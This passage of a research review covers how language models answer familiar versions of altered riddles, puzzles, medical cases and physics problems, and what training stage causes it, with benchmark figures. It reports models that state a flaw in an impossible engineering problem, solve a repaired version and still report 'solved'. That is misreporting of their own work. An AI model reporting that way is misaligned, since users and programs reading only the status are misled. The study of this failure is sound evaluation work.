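The best overall English scores were 75.7% for o3, 74.7% for the smaller o3-mini and 73.7% for GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps, and the thinking Qwen model did score higher overall than the non-thinking one, at 54.2% against 40.3%. But most of that gain came from typos, formatting and deliberate mistakes. On instructional induction, the thinking model did six points worse in English and six points better in Chinese. On question correction, it did far worse in both languages. In one question-correction prompt, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to say how many they assemble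 in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so none is correct.

### Altered versions of well-known problems

Altered riddles test the same thing more directly, because each can be compared with its original. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, which works because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people.

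Nine models answered each riddle ten times without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 35% and GPT-5.4 from 86% to 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96% to 86%. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, or about 45% of all answers to them, the model looked for a trick that was no longer there. This count includes any clever reinterpretation, not just the one the original riddle called for.

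People did the opposite, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The comparison makes people look somewhat better because the researchers dropped trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, whereas the models had evidently seen many of the riddles before. Many altered riddles also still end with "How is this possible?", which hints at a trick.

This habit extends beyond riddles to other puzzles and to medical cases. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Eleven models that nearly always solved the classics often answered the variants with remembered solutions. *MedEinst* (2026) altered medical cases so that the familiar diagnosis no longer fitted, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell into the trap at a rate of 60.9%. Larger models were no more robust on these cases.

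In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether longer reasoning helps. They altered 84 competition-style maths problems and wrote 80 easy variants of ten well-known logic puzzles. In one variant of Fibonacci's rabbit problem, the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. Qwen3-32B treated the infertility as temporary and worked out the usual sequence.

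For each reply, a judge model also checked whether the early part of the reasoning reflected the altered conditions. The table shows the puzzle results as percentages.

| Model | Correct, no reasoning | Correct, reasoning | Took in conditions, no reasoning | Took in conditions, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 80.0 | 97.3 |
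| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 73.0 | 97.7 |

With reasoning on, both Qwen3 models identified the changed condition more often but gave the right answer much less often, because their later reasoning led away from that condition.

To see where the reasoning went, Jang and colleagues compared each of its $p$ paragraphs, $r_i$, with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one:

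$$C = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{alt}})\big]$$

$\cos$ measures how similar two texts' embeddings are, so $C$ is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy barely changed until $C$ reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers, $C$ tended to grow as the reasoning went on. Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Hints such as a note that the problem contained no typos helped less, raising accuracy on the altered problems to 36–43%.

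Reasoning seems to help more in recent models. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of physics problems that differ in one condition, so that a textbook formula works for one and fails for the other. For example, when carbon dioxide doubles, the simple linear rule gives a warming effect of 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic rule gives 3.71. In 16 configurations of open models, accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower where the formula fails, and 32% to 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the familiar formula's value. But on 46 similar traps from an existing benchmark, frontier models scored 97% to 99% with thinking on. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.0%.

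Some of the open models' errors on the physics pairs may come from lacking the right formula rather than from a pull towards the familiar one. Warning them that the standard formula didn't hold recovered at most 8.4 points, while stating the right formula closed most of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash used the familiar formula in about half of its wrong answers, whether it had just judged that formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%).

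### Impossible problems answered as if they were sound

Noticing a fault in a question and answering a different question anyway is not the same mistake as never checking for faults. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) separates the two by testing 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a solvable version and a version in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible. Two independent solvers checked every answer. The prompt didn't mention possible flaws, and every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

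In one pair of problems, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads make the beam's left end rise by 3.49 millimetres. The solvable version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this. In the impossible version, the gauge shows the same end 2.84 millimetres lower. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then solved the beam without the gauge reading and reported "solved".

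Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it reported "cannot solve" or withheld an answer, and as a miss otherwise. In the first round of tests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving doesn't fully explain the differences. On the benchmark's separate solvable problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed ones.

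Two AI coders who couldn't see the models' names sorted 232 misses into three classes:

- Noted: the reply states the flaw but still reports "solved".
- Misjudged: the reply runs a check that would reveal the flaw and draws the wrong conclusion from it.
- Unexamined: the reply neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it.

The coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but no human expert checked their labels. Haiku 4.5's misses were mostly unexamined, and Sonnet 5 misjudged 14 of the 30 flawed problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together had 12 misses in 90 replies, and in all 12 the model stated the flaw. In 11, it also answered a repaired version of the problem and reported the original as solved.

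An engineer who reads such a reply will learn about the repair and might find it useful, but a program that reads only the status won't detect it. Five of the 11 replies mentioned the repair in prose but not in the structured part of the answer. Eight of the 11 came from the beam-and-gauge family, where ignoring one odd reading is natural, so these cases don't show how common the habit is across engineering.

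The answer form's wording may also have encouraged this, because "cannot solve" fits poorly when a model has just repaired and solved the problem. Yang and Wang retested four models with a form that offered "flawed" instead and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table compares the two forms on the same pairs.

| Model | Rejected, "cannot solve" form | Rejected, "flawed" form | Sound twins solved, "cannot solve" form | Sound twins solved, "flawed" form |
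|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 | 7 |

The new form eliminated nearly all the misses, though three of the models then solved fewer of the sound problems. It probably led models to do some checking as well as report flaws better, because Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw at all in most of its earlier misses. Under the old form, Opus 5 made 12 rejections in this run, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs, so a single run is weak evidence about a model.

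### Which stage of training is responsible

A model's tendency to answer a more familiar question than the one asked could arise at three stages of training. If it comes from pretraining, the base model should already show it, most strongly on problems that appear most often in its training data. If it comes from supervised fine-tuning, it should increase sharply at that stage. If it comes from reinforcement learning with a scorer that mistakenly rewards such answers, it should grow during that training, and grow less with a better scorer.

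The evidence for pretraining as a cause is fairly good. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and measured how well it reproduced the rest. A one-standard-deviation improvement in recall was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original riddle and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. Fine-tuning data can contain riddles too, but pretraining is the likelier source of text that models have memorized. Familiarity doesn't always have this effect. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, and three small models chose the original solution no more often than expected, though they may never have seen those puzzles.

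Zhang and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning, because annotators try to write clean, correct, well-organised answers. But they tested only finished models, which have been through every training stage, so their results can't show that this stage is the cause. The models could usually produce the right behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 replies and kept the best-scoring one, four of five models scored close to or above 90%.

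Two studies of published checkpoints found a sharp change at fine-tuning, though neither used altered problems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed Tülu 3 through its training stages and found that it declined questions with missing information much less often after fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how often models give the same one-word answer as other models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share rose from 23% to 54% at fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. Base models already ranked the common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, so fine-tuning may mostly make a model give the answer it already ranked first. Some of the increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

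Reinforcement learning can add to the problem even when the scorer makes no mistakes. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on solvable maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Afterwards the models declined at most 8% of unanswerable maths questions, even though every prompt invited them to say "I don't know". One question doesn't say how a series of numbers begins, and a trained model assumed the series had 18 numbers and answered 37. When Shi and colleagues made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded refusals on those, three of the four models declined 73% to 90% of the unanswerable questions in the paper's own test set. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports that rewarding refusals and clarifications improved both. These results suggest that what the reward covers matters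 more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

Ran and colleagues come closest to the comparison that would separate the causes. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and tested it before and after on kinds of physics problem left out of training. On problems where the familiar formula fails, accuracy rose by only 2 to 9 points across versions of the training, but the share of wrong answers that matched the familiar formula rose from 31% to about 51%. That share didn't rise with random rewards. Suppose 80% of answers were wrong before training and 71% after. Wrong answers matching the familiar formula would then have risen from 25% of all answers to 36%, even though the model made fewer errors.

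A program checked the answers here, so scorer error doesn't explain the rise. The rise probably happened because training made the model better at carrying out the standard formula, so it now gets exactly the familiar value where it would once have made a mistake. A comparison of the model before and after training is therefore not enough to show that a scorer was at fault.

To test whether a weak scorer causes a finished model to answer the more familiar question, researchers would need to train the same policy once with the weak scorer and once with a repaired one, then test both versions on altered problems. They should report the share of all answers that match the original problem's answer. They should also test the original problems, since a model that can't solve them is unlikely to reproduce their answers. Running the same problems on the base and fine-tuned checkpoints would show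 how much of the tendency existed before fine-tuning. A judge built on a similar language model may also be biased toward these answers, in which case its rewards could preserve a tendency from pretraining without having created it.
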